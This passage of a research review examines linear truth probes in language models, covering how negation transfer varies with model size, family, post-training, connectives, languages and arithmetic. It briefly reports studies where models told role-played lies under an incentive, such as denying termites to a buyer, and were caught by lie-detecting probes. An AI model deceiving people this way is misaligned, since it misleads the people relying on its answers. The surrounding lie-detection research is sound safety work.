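Vicidomini measured both knowledge and truth signals in 14 models. The know-rate is the share of 200 prompts that a model completed with the correct fact. The AUROCs come from 250 pairs of affirmative sentences in CounterFact, a collection of factual claims. One column gives the AUROC for a single direction, the dominant difference between the true and false sentences, and the other gives it for a linear probe trained on the full activations.

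| Model | Know-rate | Single direction | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |

In both families, truth is easier to read in larger models, which also have higher know-rates. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B helps to separate the effect of size from that of know-rate. It has the same number of layers and the same activation size as Qwen2.5-3B, but Alibaba trained it further on code. It has the same know-rate as the 1.5B model and almost identical AUROCs. In this one case, the truth signal follows knowledge more closely than parameter count.

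One model is weak evidence, since a know-rate from 200 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points. The relation also does not always hold between families, as Llama-3.2-1B has a higher know-rate than Qwen2.5-1.5B but a lower AUROC along the single direction. Vicidomini notes that the know-rate partly depends on how each family tends to phrase its completions, and so compares it only within families.

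A lack of knowledge can't explain the flip, because Qwen2.5-1.5B could hardly rank negated statements almost perfectly backwards without representing which ones are true. But a lack of knowledge could easily explain AUROCs near 0.5, which is where the threshold in Bao and colleagues' experiment lies. A fair comparison of model sizes would include only facts that every model can state correctly.

### Series of models that differ mainly in size

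The Qwen2.5 rows are close to a controlled series because the models share a developer and generation and were measured with the same procedure. But Vicidomini ran the series on affirmative sentences and reports negation results only for the 1.5B model. The series therefore shows that truth in general becomes easier to read between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not whether *t_G* becomes stronger relative to *t_P*.

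*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers negation in two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Transfer succeeds in both, so the results can't show the size at which it begins. Computing the shares of *t_G* and *t_P* at each layer of both models could still show whether the crossover comes earlier in the larger one.

Size can affect the truth signal in ways unrelated to polarity. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares how the vector from false to true changes when a statement follows relevant or irrelevant text. The two kinds of text differ mainly in their effect on the vector's direction in larger models and on its length in smaller ones. This is a reason to report lengths as well as cosines in work on negation. The cosine between *t_A* and *t_N* reflects the relative lengths of *t_G* and *t_P*, so it can be the same whether *t_G* and *t_P* are both long or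 both short.

Pythia, a set of models from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a better series. Its standard models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order. A researcher could fit *t_A* and *t_N* at every layer of each model and plot the cosine between them against depth. If small models only reach the later stage deeper in the network, all the curves would end above zero but cross it at different depths. If small models never reach that stage, their curves would stay below zero. The main difficulty is that the smallest Pythia models have learned few facts, so the shared set of test statements might be very small. Qwen2.5, with sizes up to 72 billion parameters, would be a useful second series.

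### Changes during training

Researchers can also separate the effects of size and training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. All the checkpoints have the same number of parameters, but later ones have been trained on more text. If *t_G* overtakes *t_P* in later checkpoints, size is not the only factor, and a small model might just need more training.

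*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied how truth directions arise in tiny transformers. Each training sequence contained two made-up facts, *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are their attributes. Both attributes were correct with probability *ρ* and random otherwise. A network that detects that the first fact is false can therefore lower its confidence in the second.

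With a very large number of possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the average prediction error by

*H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits per second attribute. The saving is a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The networks still learned to separate true from false at 99%. They did so in two stages, first memorizing the individual facts within a few steps and then, over a much longer period, developing a linear separation.

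The pattern that drives this, false statements occurring together, also appears in real text, though weakly. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that about 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite status were false. If false mentions were independent, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

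Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the signal arises in the simplest version of the network. After reading the subject, the network retrieves the attribute it has memorized and compares it with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the activation vector cancel and it becomes shorter. A normalization step then rescales every activation to the same length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

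This mechanism detects a match between subject and attribute. None of the made-up facts contain "not", so each is true exactly when its subject and attribute match, and the experiment can't distinguish *t_G* from *t_P*. The mechanism would still detect a match in "Paris is not in France", even though that sentence is false. If *t_P* reflects association, the mechanism is therefore a better model of how *t_P* might arise than of how *t_G* does. Adding negated facts to the training data could show whether *t_G* appears in a further stage.

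*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) instead follows full-sized models, training linear probes for five aspects of trustworthiness on successive checkpoints. These include the first 60 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, whose whole training history is public. Adding a direction from a later checkpoint to the activations of a fine-tuned version of the model raised its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, from 0.47 to 0.67. A direction from pretraining can evidently remain useful after fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't compare affirmative and negated statements.

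The same checkpoints would also be useful for studying negation. If association appears first during training, as it seems to across layers, the cosine between *t_A* and *t_N* should be strongly negative in early checkpoints, even in late layers, and should rise as training continues.

### No threshold in sight

Current results don't support a specific parameter count at which truth probes begin to transfer between affirmative and negated statements. Among the Llama 2 models, the change appears to fall between 7 and 13 billion parameters. But Mistral-7B does about as well as Llama-2-13B, and probes transfer on city statements in Gemma-2-2b. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, however, failed on negated facts in the larger, original LLaMA 30b. They also used late layers, so probing too early in the network can't explain the failure. Their probes and sentences differed from those in the other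 studies, so the comparison isn't clean, but a threshold that held across models would still have to be consistent with their result.

There is better support for the weaker claim that, within a single generation of models from one developer, truth directions tend to transfer better in the larger models. The evidence comes mainly from two pairs of Llama models and the broader gains in generalization from LLaMA-2-7B to 13B and 70B.

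There is little evidence about models with more than 70 billion parameters. The largest models in both *The Geometry of Truth* and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* have 70 billion, and Bao and colleagues say their hypothesis remains untested on more advanced models such as GPT-4. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models like GPT-4, but they can read those of Llama-3.1-405B, which belongs to the same generation as the 8B and 70B versions. However, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct already passes on all six topics, so a larger model can't pass on more. A useful test would have to measure how far *t_G* exceeds *t_P*, or use sentences on which the 70B model still fails.

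## Differences between model families and the effect of post-training

Most of the evidence on size comes from Meta's Llama models. Other companies train on different text and build networks of different depths, so their models might represent truth differently even at the same size.

### Five more models

Bürger and colleagues repeated their analysis of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on five more models from Meta, Google and Mistral AI, using the same rule to choose each model's layer.

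| Model | Company | Layers in total | Layer used | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | Meta | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| LLaMA3-8B (base) | Meta | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral AI | 32 | 13 | 41% |
| Gemma-2-27B-Instruct | Google | 46 | about 20 | 43% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | Google | 28 | 16 | 57% |

In every model they found a plane in which true and false statements separate, and they describe the results as similar to those for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They fitted the general direction *t_G* on affirmative and negated statements together, so the results show that it can be recovered in all five models, but not whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements would transfer to negated ones.

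The rule for choosing a layer may make *t_G* and *t_P* look more evenly matched than they are in most of the network, but it can't produce a signal that reverses under negation in a model that has none. If Mistral-7B had only a general truth direction, the analysis would have found one dimension at any layer.

The best layer comes later in Gemma-7B than in the other models, at 57% of its depth. Gemma-2-27B peaks at 43%, so the late peak is not common to all of Google's models. Comparing families at the same layer number, or even at the same relative depth, may therefore mean comparing different stages of processing.

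### The weak general direction in Gemma-7B

Bürger and colleagues note that for Gemma-7B in particular, classification could be much more accurate if it used *t_P* as well as *t_G*. So the general direction, *t_G*, exists in this model, but true and false statements overlap more along it than along both directions together, and much of the truth signal lies along *t_P*.

To use *t_P*, a classifier also has to detect whether a statement is negated, because a high score along *t_P* comes equally often from true affirmative statements and false negated ones. Suppose *t_G* has length 1 and *t_P* has length 2, at right angles, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The average true and false statements are then 2 units apart along *t_G*, and a classifier with its threshold halfway between them is right about 84% of the time. If the classifier also uses the *t_P* score, reversing its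 sign for negated statements, the averages are about 4.5 units apart and the accuracy rises to nearly 99%.

This procedure multiplies two scores, polarity and *t_P*, so no linear classifier can carry it out. TTPD leaves out *t_P*, and Bürger and colleagues suggest a non-linear classifier as a possible improvement on it.

*t_P* could also help in a simpler way if it isn't perpendicular to *t_G*. Say *t_G* has length 2, *t_P* has length 4 and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The table gives each group's average score, measured from the centre of its dataset, along *t_G* and along the direction perpendicular to *t_P* in the plane of the two vectors.

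| Statements | Along *t_G* | Perpendicular to *t_P* |
|---|---|---|
| true, affirmative | 4 | 1.7 |
| false, affirmative | −4 | −1.7 |
| true, negated | 0 | 1.7 |
| false, negated | 0 | −1.7 |

Here *t_G* can't separate true from false negated statements at all, while the other direction works equally well on affirmative and negated statements. An ordinary linear classifier trained on both polarities could find that direction without detecting polarity first. The comment on Gemma-7B is compatible with either arrangement, so it doesn't show whether Gemma-7B requires a new kind of classifier or only a better choice of direction.

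In both examples *t_P* is twice as long as *t_G*, so a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements would reverse on negated ones. A probe on Gemma-7B at layer 16 may well do the same, though a weak *t_G* could also come from large scatter, with no reversal. Gemma-2-2b, a newer Google model with less than a third as many parameters, passes the transfer test on city statements in its later layers. If the Gemma-7B probe does reverse, either model generation matters more than size here or Gemma-7B reaches the same stage after layer 16.

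Accuracy can mislead in comparisons between model families. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, TTPD misclassified about 200 city statements even though true and false ones separated perfectly along *t_G*. The misclassified statements were all false, because the threshold TTPD had learned from other topics was too low for cities. TTPD also failed on statements about where inventors lived, but there the direction itself didn't separate true from false. A family with lower accuracy could therefore have a good general direction and a badly placed threshold, and only the AUROC can distinguish this from a poor direction.

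### Before and after instruction training

Companies first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This second stage, post-training, rewards truthful answers at least some of the time, so it might strengthen *t_G*.

The base version of LLaMA3-8B already has both *t_G* and *t_P*, so these directions arise in pretraining. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 for both the base and instruction-trained versions. The reversal on negated statements also occurs in base models, including OLMo 2 and Apertus, so it isn't a side effect of training a model to chat.

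Bao and colleagues tested four Llama models in both versions. Post-training moved the best layer from 12 to 13 in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left it unchanged in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. A shift of one layer is too small to read much into. For the same chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, Bürger and colleagues chose layer 14 and Bao and colleagues chose layer 13, so two studies of one model differ by as much as any base model differs from its instruction-trained version. (Bao and colleagues count layers from zero, which may account for some of this.)

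Post-training changed the number of topics on which probes transferred only in Llama-3.1-70B, where it rose from five to six because one more topic crossed an AUROC of 0.5. This is the only sign in these data that post-training strengthens *t_G*.

But the count would miss a fairly large improvement. If *t_G* and *t_P* are at right angles, *t_P* has length 4, and post-training lengthens *t_G* from 5 to 7, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions rises from 0.22 to 0.51. The count would not change, because a mean-difference probe would transfer in both versions. So the evidence rules out a dramatic effect, such as post-training turning a reversed probe into a working one across most topics, but not a moderate one. Comparing the lengths of *t_G* and *t_P* at every layer, using activations from both versions, could settle this.

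### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) reports a more positive result for post-training, but on a different kind of judgement. It used contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, to look for a difference between harmful and safe claims, such as the pair "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

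They added "Yes" and "No" to each sentence of a pair, which gives four inputs, and trained the probe on these. Separation accuracy measures how often the scores then distinguish safe sentences from harmful ones. They also define two measures of consistency. If *s* and *h* are the probe's scores for the safe and the harmful sentence, with the added answer as a subscript, the contradiction index is

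*s*(yes) × *h*(yes) + *s*(no) × *h*(no).

The first measure is 0 when the probe fully accepts one sentence and fully rejects the other, and 1 when the probe fully accepts both. The other measure, polar consistency, compares the score for accepting one sentence with the score for rejecting its opposite. It is close to zero when the two scores match, and negative when the answers "Yes" and "No" lead to opposite preferences. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything also has a polar consistency of zero, so the measure is informative only in layers that separate the sentences.

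The study covers 16 models. Nine have fewer than 2 billion parameters: three versions of DeBERTa, three GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, and three bert2BERT models. The other seven are three versions of Llama 3 8B and four Gemma models with 2 or 9 billion parameters.

| | Layers with accuracy of about 0.625 or more | Layers with accuracy of 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 19% | 1.6% |
| Large models | 52.4% | 28% |

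Even in layers with an accuracy of at least 0.75, the probe was not very decisive, with a median contradiction index of 0.41 among large models. A probe that gives 0.71 to the right answer and 0.29 to the wrong one has an index of about 0.41, and one that gives 0.5 to everything has an index of 0.5.

Sadiekh and colleagues also compared architectures. In encoders such as DeBERTa, each token can draw on the words before and after it, while in decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama it can draw only on those before it. bert2BERT combines an encoder with a decoder. Median accuracy differed by 0.009 between encoders and decoders, polar consistency by 0.016 and the contradiction index by 0.023, although encoder scores varied less. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the signal is about equally strong in both architectures.

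The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The comparison seems to leave out Llama and Gemma, since its 102 encoder layers and 102 decoder layers for each dataset add up to the 204 layers of the small models. Few of those layers separated harmful from safe sentences well, and two groups of layers that mostly fail will have similar medians whatever their architecture.

### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

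One of the datasets consists entirely of sentences paired with their negations, 1,250 sentences in all. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful sentences and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only "not" would be about 53% accurate. This is a better design than pairing affirmative harmful claims with negated safe ones, where detecting "not" would give a perfect score.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and repeated the analysis. In the large models, polar consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between strictly negated pairs and a mixed set that also includes rephrased pairs changed these measures by only 0.030 and 0.073. Small models, which had already shown little separation, did not get worse in the same way.

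The probe can't have relied on the extra word in the middle of the sentence or the change in length, because the "ttt" control also adds a word and lengthens the sentence. The large models' activations reflect what "not" does to a harmful claim. If a model represented only the association between a group and an insult, it would represent the insult and its denial alike, and the probe could not separate them.

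The distinction this probe draws is still far from factual truth. The label "safe" depends on whether a sentence is acceptable to say, which a model could represent through sentiment or social approval without representing whether the sentence is true. In these pairs, acceptable claims also tend to be accurate, so a probe that detects acceptability and one that detects truth would get similar scores. Testing on harmless falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Japan", would distinguish the two. The training data also contain both affirmative and negated sentences, so the probe's success is evidence that a direction for harm can be recovered, but it doesn't show whether a direction learned from affirmative sentences alone would transfer to negated ones.

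The study's focus on harmful claims also limits what it can show about post-training. Instruction-trained models had higher accuracy and better consistency than base models, and their scores varied less. But companies train chat models specifically to recognize and refuse harmful content, and one of the Llama versions is a guard model, which Meta built to flag such content. Better results on harmful claims therefore don't show that the same training strengthens a general direction for facts about cities or chemical elements.

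### Newer models

Results on more recent families suggest that truth can be recovered from their activations, but they don't measure the balance between *t_G* and *t_P*. *Social Priors* found perfect separation along *t_G* in Qwen3-32B at layer 49 of 64, or 77% of the way through. That is far deeper than any layer Bürger and colleagues examined, and one would expect *t_G* to have overtaken *t_P* by that depth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found that negating the statements did not change probe performance in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. If that holds at early layers too, these models differ from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the probe reverses at some layers but not others.

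Bürger et al., Bao et al. and Sadiekh et al. all tested dense models, in which every token passes through all of each layer's parameters. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. The outputs still add to one vector per token, so researchers can fit *t_G* and *t_P* in the same way. But the router might send the end of a negated sentence to different experts from the end of an affirmative one. The truth signal would then come from two partly separate sources, which might not write it in the same direction.

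Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. At the end of "Paris is not in Japan." they have not yet written anything, so a probe there captures only what the model computes in a single pass through its layers. The model could represent association at that point and resolve the negation later, in its written reasoning. Testing the activations both at the full stop and after the reasoning would show whether this happens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would be a good test case because they are open reasoning models with a mixture of experts.

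Model families are harder to compare on real lies than on factual statements. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, produced in 12 settings meant to elicit deception. A check by GPT-5, which had full information about the truth, changed about a quarter of the candidate labels. The examples are also the models' own outputs, so the test sentences differ between families. Differences between families are much easier to interpret with the city statements, because every model gets the same sentences and the labels are hardly in doubt.

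### What "universal" covers

"Universal" has at least two meanings in this literature. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tests whether a single boundary inside one model separates true from false across many tasks. It reports that, for probes trained on more than 40 datasets, the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. This agrees with the results for "not", where adding more affirmative sentences doesn't help but adding a different kind of sentence does. Bürger and colleagues use "universal" to mean that the same two-dimensional structure appears in different models.

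In their sense, the claim holds up well when it comes to recovering a truth direction. The Llama, Mistral and Gemma models they tested, as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-32B, all have a general direction that separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. A signal that reverses under "not" is nearly as widespread. Llama-2-7B comes closest to a counterexample because its truth signal is weak on most topics, but Bao and colleagues did not train probes on both affirmative and negated statements for that model.

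The same structure recurs across models, but the vector itself does not. An activation has 3,072 entries in Gemma-7B and 5,120 in LLaMA2-13B, so researchers have to fit *t_G* separately for each model. Its strength also varies, as Gemma-7B illustrates, and so does the depth at which the truth signal peaks. Even two models from Meta differ in which kinds of statements reverse, since number comparisons do so in LLaMA2-13B but not in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

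Bürger and colleagues see their result as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, which suggest that the representations of advanced AI models are converging. The recurrence of *t_G* and *t_P* fits that view, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. All of these models are transformers trained to predict largely similar text, and any such model needs both the association between Paris and France and some way of handling "not". Testing for convergence would require measuring whether the ratio of *t_G* to *t_P* becomes more similar across companies as their models improve, and six models from three companies, each measured at one layer, are too few for that.

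## How far the general direction reaches beyond "not"

A truth direction that works with and without "not" could still fail on "or", on German or on arithmetic. Researchers who call a direction "general" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that true statements score higher than false ones, both with and without "not". A stronger claim is that this also holds for other logical forms, including "and", "or", double negation and phrases such as "it is false that". The strongest is that a model has one direction for all truth, whether it recalls a fact, works out a sum or finds the answer in its prompt. Success on negated city statements supports only the weakest claim.

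### The TTPD classifier

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on *t_G* called TTPD, short for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. They train it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, in four steps:

1. Fit *t_G* by least squares.
2. Fit the polarity direction **p**, which points from negated to affirmative statements, by logistic regression.
3. Project each activation onto *t_G* and **p**, which reduces its 4,096 numbers to two.
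4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts truth from those two numbers.

TTPD labels a statement with activation *a* as true if

*w*₁(*t_G · a*) + *w*₂(**p** *· a*) + *b* > 0.

The polarity term adjusts the threshold along *t_G* to the statement's polarity.

The table compares TTPD with three other linear classifiers on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. To test unseen topics, Bürger and colleagues again held out one topic at a time. To test role-played lies, they trained on the simple factual statements and tested on replies the model wrote itself.

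| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-played lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Mean difference | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

On unseen topics, TTPD does no better than logistic regression. With balanced training data, the mean difference also points along *t_G*, so TTPD's small lead over the mean-difference probe must come almost entirely from the polarity term. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the two classifiers also gave similar outputs on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

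### Lies in role-play

The role-play test uses 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, a buyer asks an estate agent whether a house has any problems with bugs. The prompt describes either a house without an infestation or one with hidden termites that the agent badly needs to sell. The model denied any problem in similar words both times, so its answer about the house with termites was a lie. The relevant fact appears only in the prompt, so this task differs from judging facts the model learned in training.

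The model wrote four replies to each version, 208 in all, and Bürger sorted them by hand. The accuracies in the table cover only half of these replies, the 55 that were clearly truthful and the 49 that were clear lies. TTPD was right on 85% of the 23 truthful but ambiguous replies and 59% of the 18 ambiguous lies. Over all 145 replies that he could label as truthful or lying, its accuracy works out to about 88%.

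The test is also small, with 104 clear replies. The paper gives a margin of ±1.5 points for TTPD, which reflects only the variation between training runs. The choice of replies would add a standard error of about 2.4 points even if the replies were independent, and replies to the same scenario aren't. TTPD's lead over the mean-difference probe is three or four replies and could be chance. Its lead over logistic regression is about fifteen replies, most of them lies. TTPD caught 91% of the clear lies, and logistic regression caught 57%.

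A classifier could also do well here by detecting the incentive to lie, since the model mostly lied when it had one. Bürger and colleagues checked this using honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, though there were only six. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average, whereas a classifier that detected the incentive should have got most of them wrong.

### A wrong threshold or a wrong direction

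TTPD sometimes fails even when *t_G* separates true from false, because the threshold is in the wrong place. This happened with the false city statements that TTPD classified as true. It also happened with the role-played replies, where the AUROC along *t_G* was about 1.00, so nearly all the errors came from the threshold. Most of those errors were lies that TTPD classified as truthful.

The two-direction equation suggests why a threshold set on one topic works badly on another. A statement's score along *t_G* includes *t_G · μ*, the contribution of its dataset's mean, which differs between topics. Suppose true statements score 2 above their topic's mean and false ones 2 below, and the threshold is 0. In a new topic whose mean is 3, true statements score 5 and false ones score 1. The classifier labels all of them true and gets half of them wrong, although the AUROC is 1. Subtracting the new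 topic's mean would fix this, but that requires a batch of statements from the topic, about half of them true, and a lie detector that scores one reply at a time has no such batch.

In other cases, such as the statements about where inventors lived and probably some of the scientific facts, the direction itself fails. Logistic regression makes this kind of error more often, and its AUROC on the role-played replies was only about 0.86. Bürger and colleagues suspect it does worse because it learns the direction and the threshold together, whereas TTPD fixes the direction first. Logistic regression also tilts its direction to avoid unrelated features in the training data, and those features probably differ between a list of cities and a sales conversation.

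### "And" and "or"

To test logical form, Bürger and colleagues joined pairs of statements on the same topic with "and" or "or". For "and", they made each part true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, so that half of the combined statements were true. TTPD, trained only on simple statements, classified both kinds of combined statement more accurately than logistic regression or contrast-consistent search. A direction fitted to both affirmative and negated statements also separated the combined statements better than one fitted to affirmative statements alone.

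Bao and colleagues did a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of probe. All four had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic for both "and" and "or", but "or" was noticeably harder for animals, chemical elements and Spanish translations.

However, AUROC is a weak test of whether the model has applied "and" or "or", because a probe that only counts the true parts of a statement could also score well.

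| Statement | True parts | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy | 2 | true |
| Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru | 1 | false |
| Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru | 1 | true |
| Paris is in Japan or Rome is in Peru | 0 | false |

Within the "and" set and within the "or" set, true statements always have more true parts than false ones. A probe that only counts true parts therefore has an AUROC of 1 on each set, even though it ignores the connective. A better test would pool the two sets, because a statement with one true part is false if the connective is "and" but true if it is "or". TTPD's accuracies are stronger evidence than a separate AUROC for each set because TTPD doesn't fit a new threshold for each connective. Even so, its polarity term could shift the threshold if "and" and "or" statements differ along **p**.

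### Other languages and wordings

Bürger and colleagues also translated 50 statements from each of the six topics, and their negations, into German. Although TTPD was trained entirely on English data, it was only a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English. *t_G* must therefore depend on more than particular English words, at least for these two languages.

Results for French and Spanish look worse. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered test sentences by negating them, adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and machine-translating them. Negation should reverse a sentence's meaning predictably, and the other changes should preserve it. For ten models from four families, they measured how unfamiliar each altered set was by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable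 to the model.

With typos and changes to punctuation and word order, the AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it sharply without making the text much less predictable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. On exam questions, the decline was slightly steeper for those the model answered correctly than for the full set, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline.

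Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered set, so their results measure whether true and false statements remain separable at all. The unchanged AUROC under negation therefore shows only that a probe trained on negated statements works on negated statements. A probe trained on affirmative statements could still completely reverse true and false when applied to negated ones.

The contrast is puzzling because retraining should make the French and Spanish test easier than the German one. Translation quality may explain part of it. A native speaker checked all the German sentences, while an automatic system translated the French and Spanish ones. If translation errors randomly reversed the truth of one sentence in ten, a probe that classified every sentence correctly would have an AUROC of 0.9 against the original labels. Testing the same checked sentences in several languages,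 with both English-trained and retrained probes, would show how much of the drop comes from the model.

The largest model in the study was also the least robust. The slope of the non-linear probe's AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. But the models' own true-or-false judgements became slightly more robust with size. Greater size may therefore help truth directions transfer across "not" without making them more robust to other changes in wording. The probes may also partly explain the result, since a 70B model's activations have more entries, which makes it easier for a probe to overfit.

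### Other kinds of negation

The standard datasets negate statements by inserting "not", but languages have many other ways to reverse a claim. The German set includes some, such as "keinen" ("no") in a sentence stating that fire needs no oxygen to burn. Double negation and "it is false that" would be especially useful because they can distinguish between two explanations of *t_P*. The table shows the sign each explanation predicts for the score along *t_P*.

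| Sentence | Truth | If *t_P* is association | If *t_P* is the XOR of truth and the word "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false that Paris is in France | false | + | − |
| It is false that Paris is in Japan | true | − | + |
| It is not the case that Paris is not in France | true | + | − |
| It is not the case that Paris is not in Japan | false | − | + |

The predictions are opposite in every row, but they would be the same if the model combined truth with whether the whole sentence reverses the claim inside it, rather than with the word "not". If *t_G* is invariant to logical form, true sentences should score higher along it in both pairs.

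The table also shows why double negation alone is a poor test of a truth probe. Two negations cancel, so association and truth match again, and a probe that detects only association would pass. The same probe would fail on statements that begin with "It is false that", which negate a claim once without using the word "not".

Evidence about prefixes such as "in-" comes from models' answers rather than from their activations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compared questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" with matching ones that used "not correct" or "not valid". Across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The four models that did better with "not" all have 3 billion parameters or fewer.

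The gap probably arises because "Is it not correct that…?" can be a request for agreement, whereas "Is it incorrect that…?" can't. The statements in probing experiments don't have this ambiguity. Still, we can't treat results for "not" as results for negation in general, and a fair test of *t_G* should also include prefixes such as "in-".

### When the text asks for an answer

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain factual statements also work to some extent on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in several question-answering tasks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the probes did better when example questions and answers preceded the question. Having three wrong answers among the five examples made almost no difference, so the probes evidently responded to the final answer and not to the truth of the text before it.

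In a practical test, the model gave 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.29% of the answers were correct. A probe labelled 80.26% of the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct. By these figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. The direction therefore generalizes from statements to answers, but much less well than it does between topics.

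In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested prompts that ask for a judgement. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the end of this longer text. For simple, negated and conjoined city statements, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to those from bare statements. But directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another.

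The question itself doesn't cause this change. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the word "Answer", the directions were again closely aligned with those from bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Perhaps the activation after "Answer" mainly prepares the model's reply, and so represents truth as an upcoming "yes" or "no". Putting a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also lowered the cosine, though by less, so part of the change doesn't depend on a request for a judgement.

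Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero even between probes that transferred with an AUROC of 0.99, so a cosine near zero doesn't mean that a probe will fail to transfer. Testing transfer directly is more informative. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to prompted versions, performance on simple and negated city statements dropped sharply, but only in certain layers. On counting tasks, the drop was large across all layers.

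Other information in the prompt can also change a probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed premises before the statement under test in Llama2-7b and OLMo-7b, and found that the truth directions were sensitive to them. This sensitivity is useful if the premise is evidence for the statement, as in the termite example, but it means that a probe's output doesn't always reflect the facts the model learned in training.

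### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check while keeping the facts simple. The table lists most of their tasks and the share of activation variance along each task's own truth direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Example | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| one negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
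| two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| counting two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| counting five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

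A probe trained on single facts works well on negated facts, pairs of facts and two-city lists, but poorly on longer lists. Training on two-city lists doesn't help. A probe trained this way has an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five-city lists. Performance already drops on three-city lists.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can take a shortcut with two-city lists by checking both cities as it would in an "and" statement. Adding up the true parts is enough to judge whether both Paris and Marseille are in France. Adding them up is not enough for "exactly 2" of five cities, because one match is too few and three are too many. In that case, the signal that works for "and" and "or" no longer ranks true statements above false ones.

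In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with one operation performs much worse on problems with two and worse still on problems with three. A probe trained on two operations has an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Probes also generalize poorly to harder problems in the other models tested, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b.

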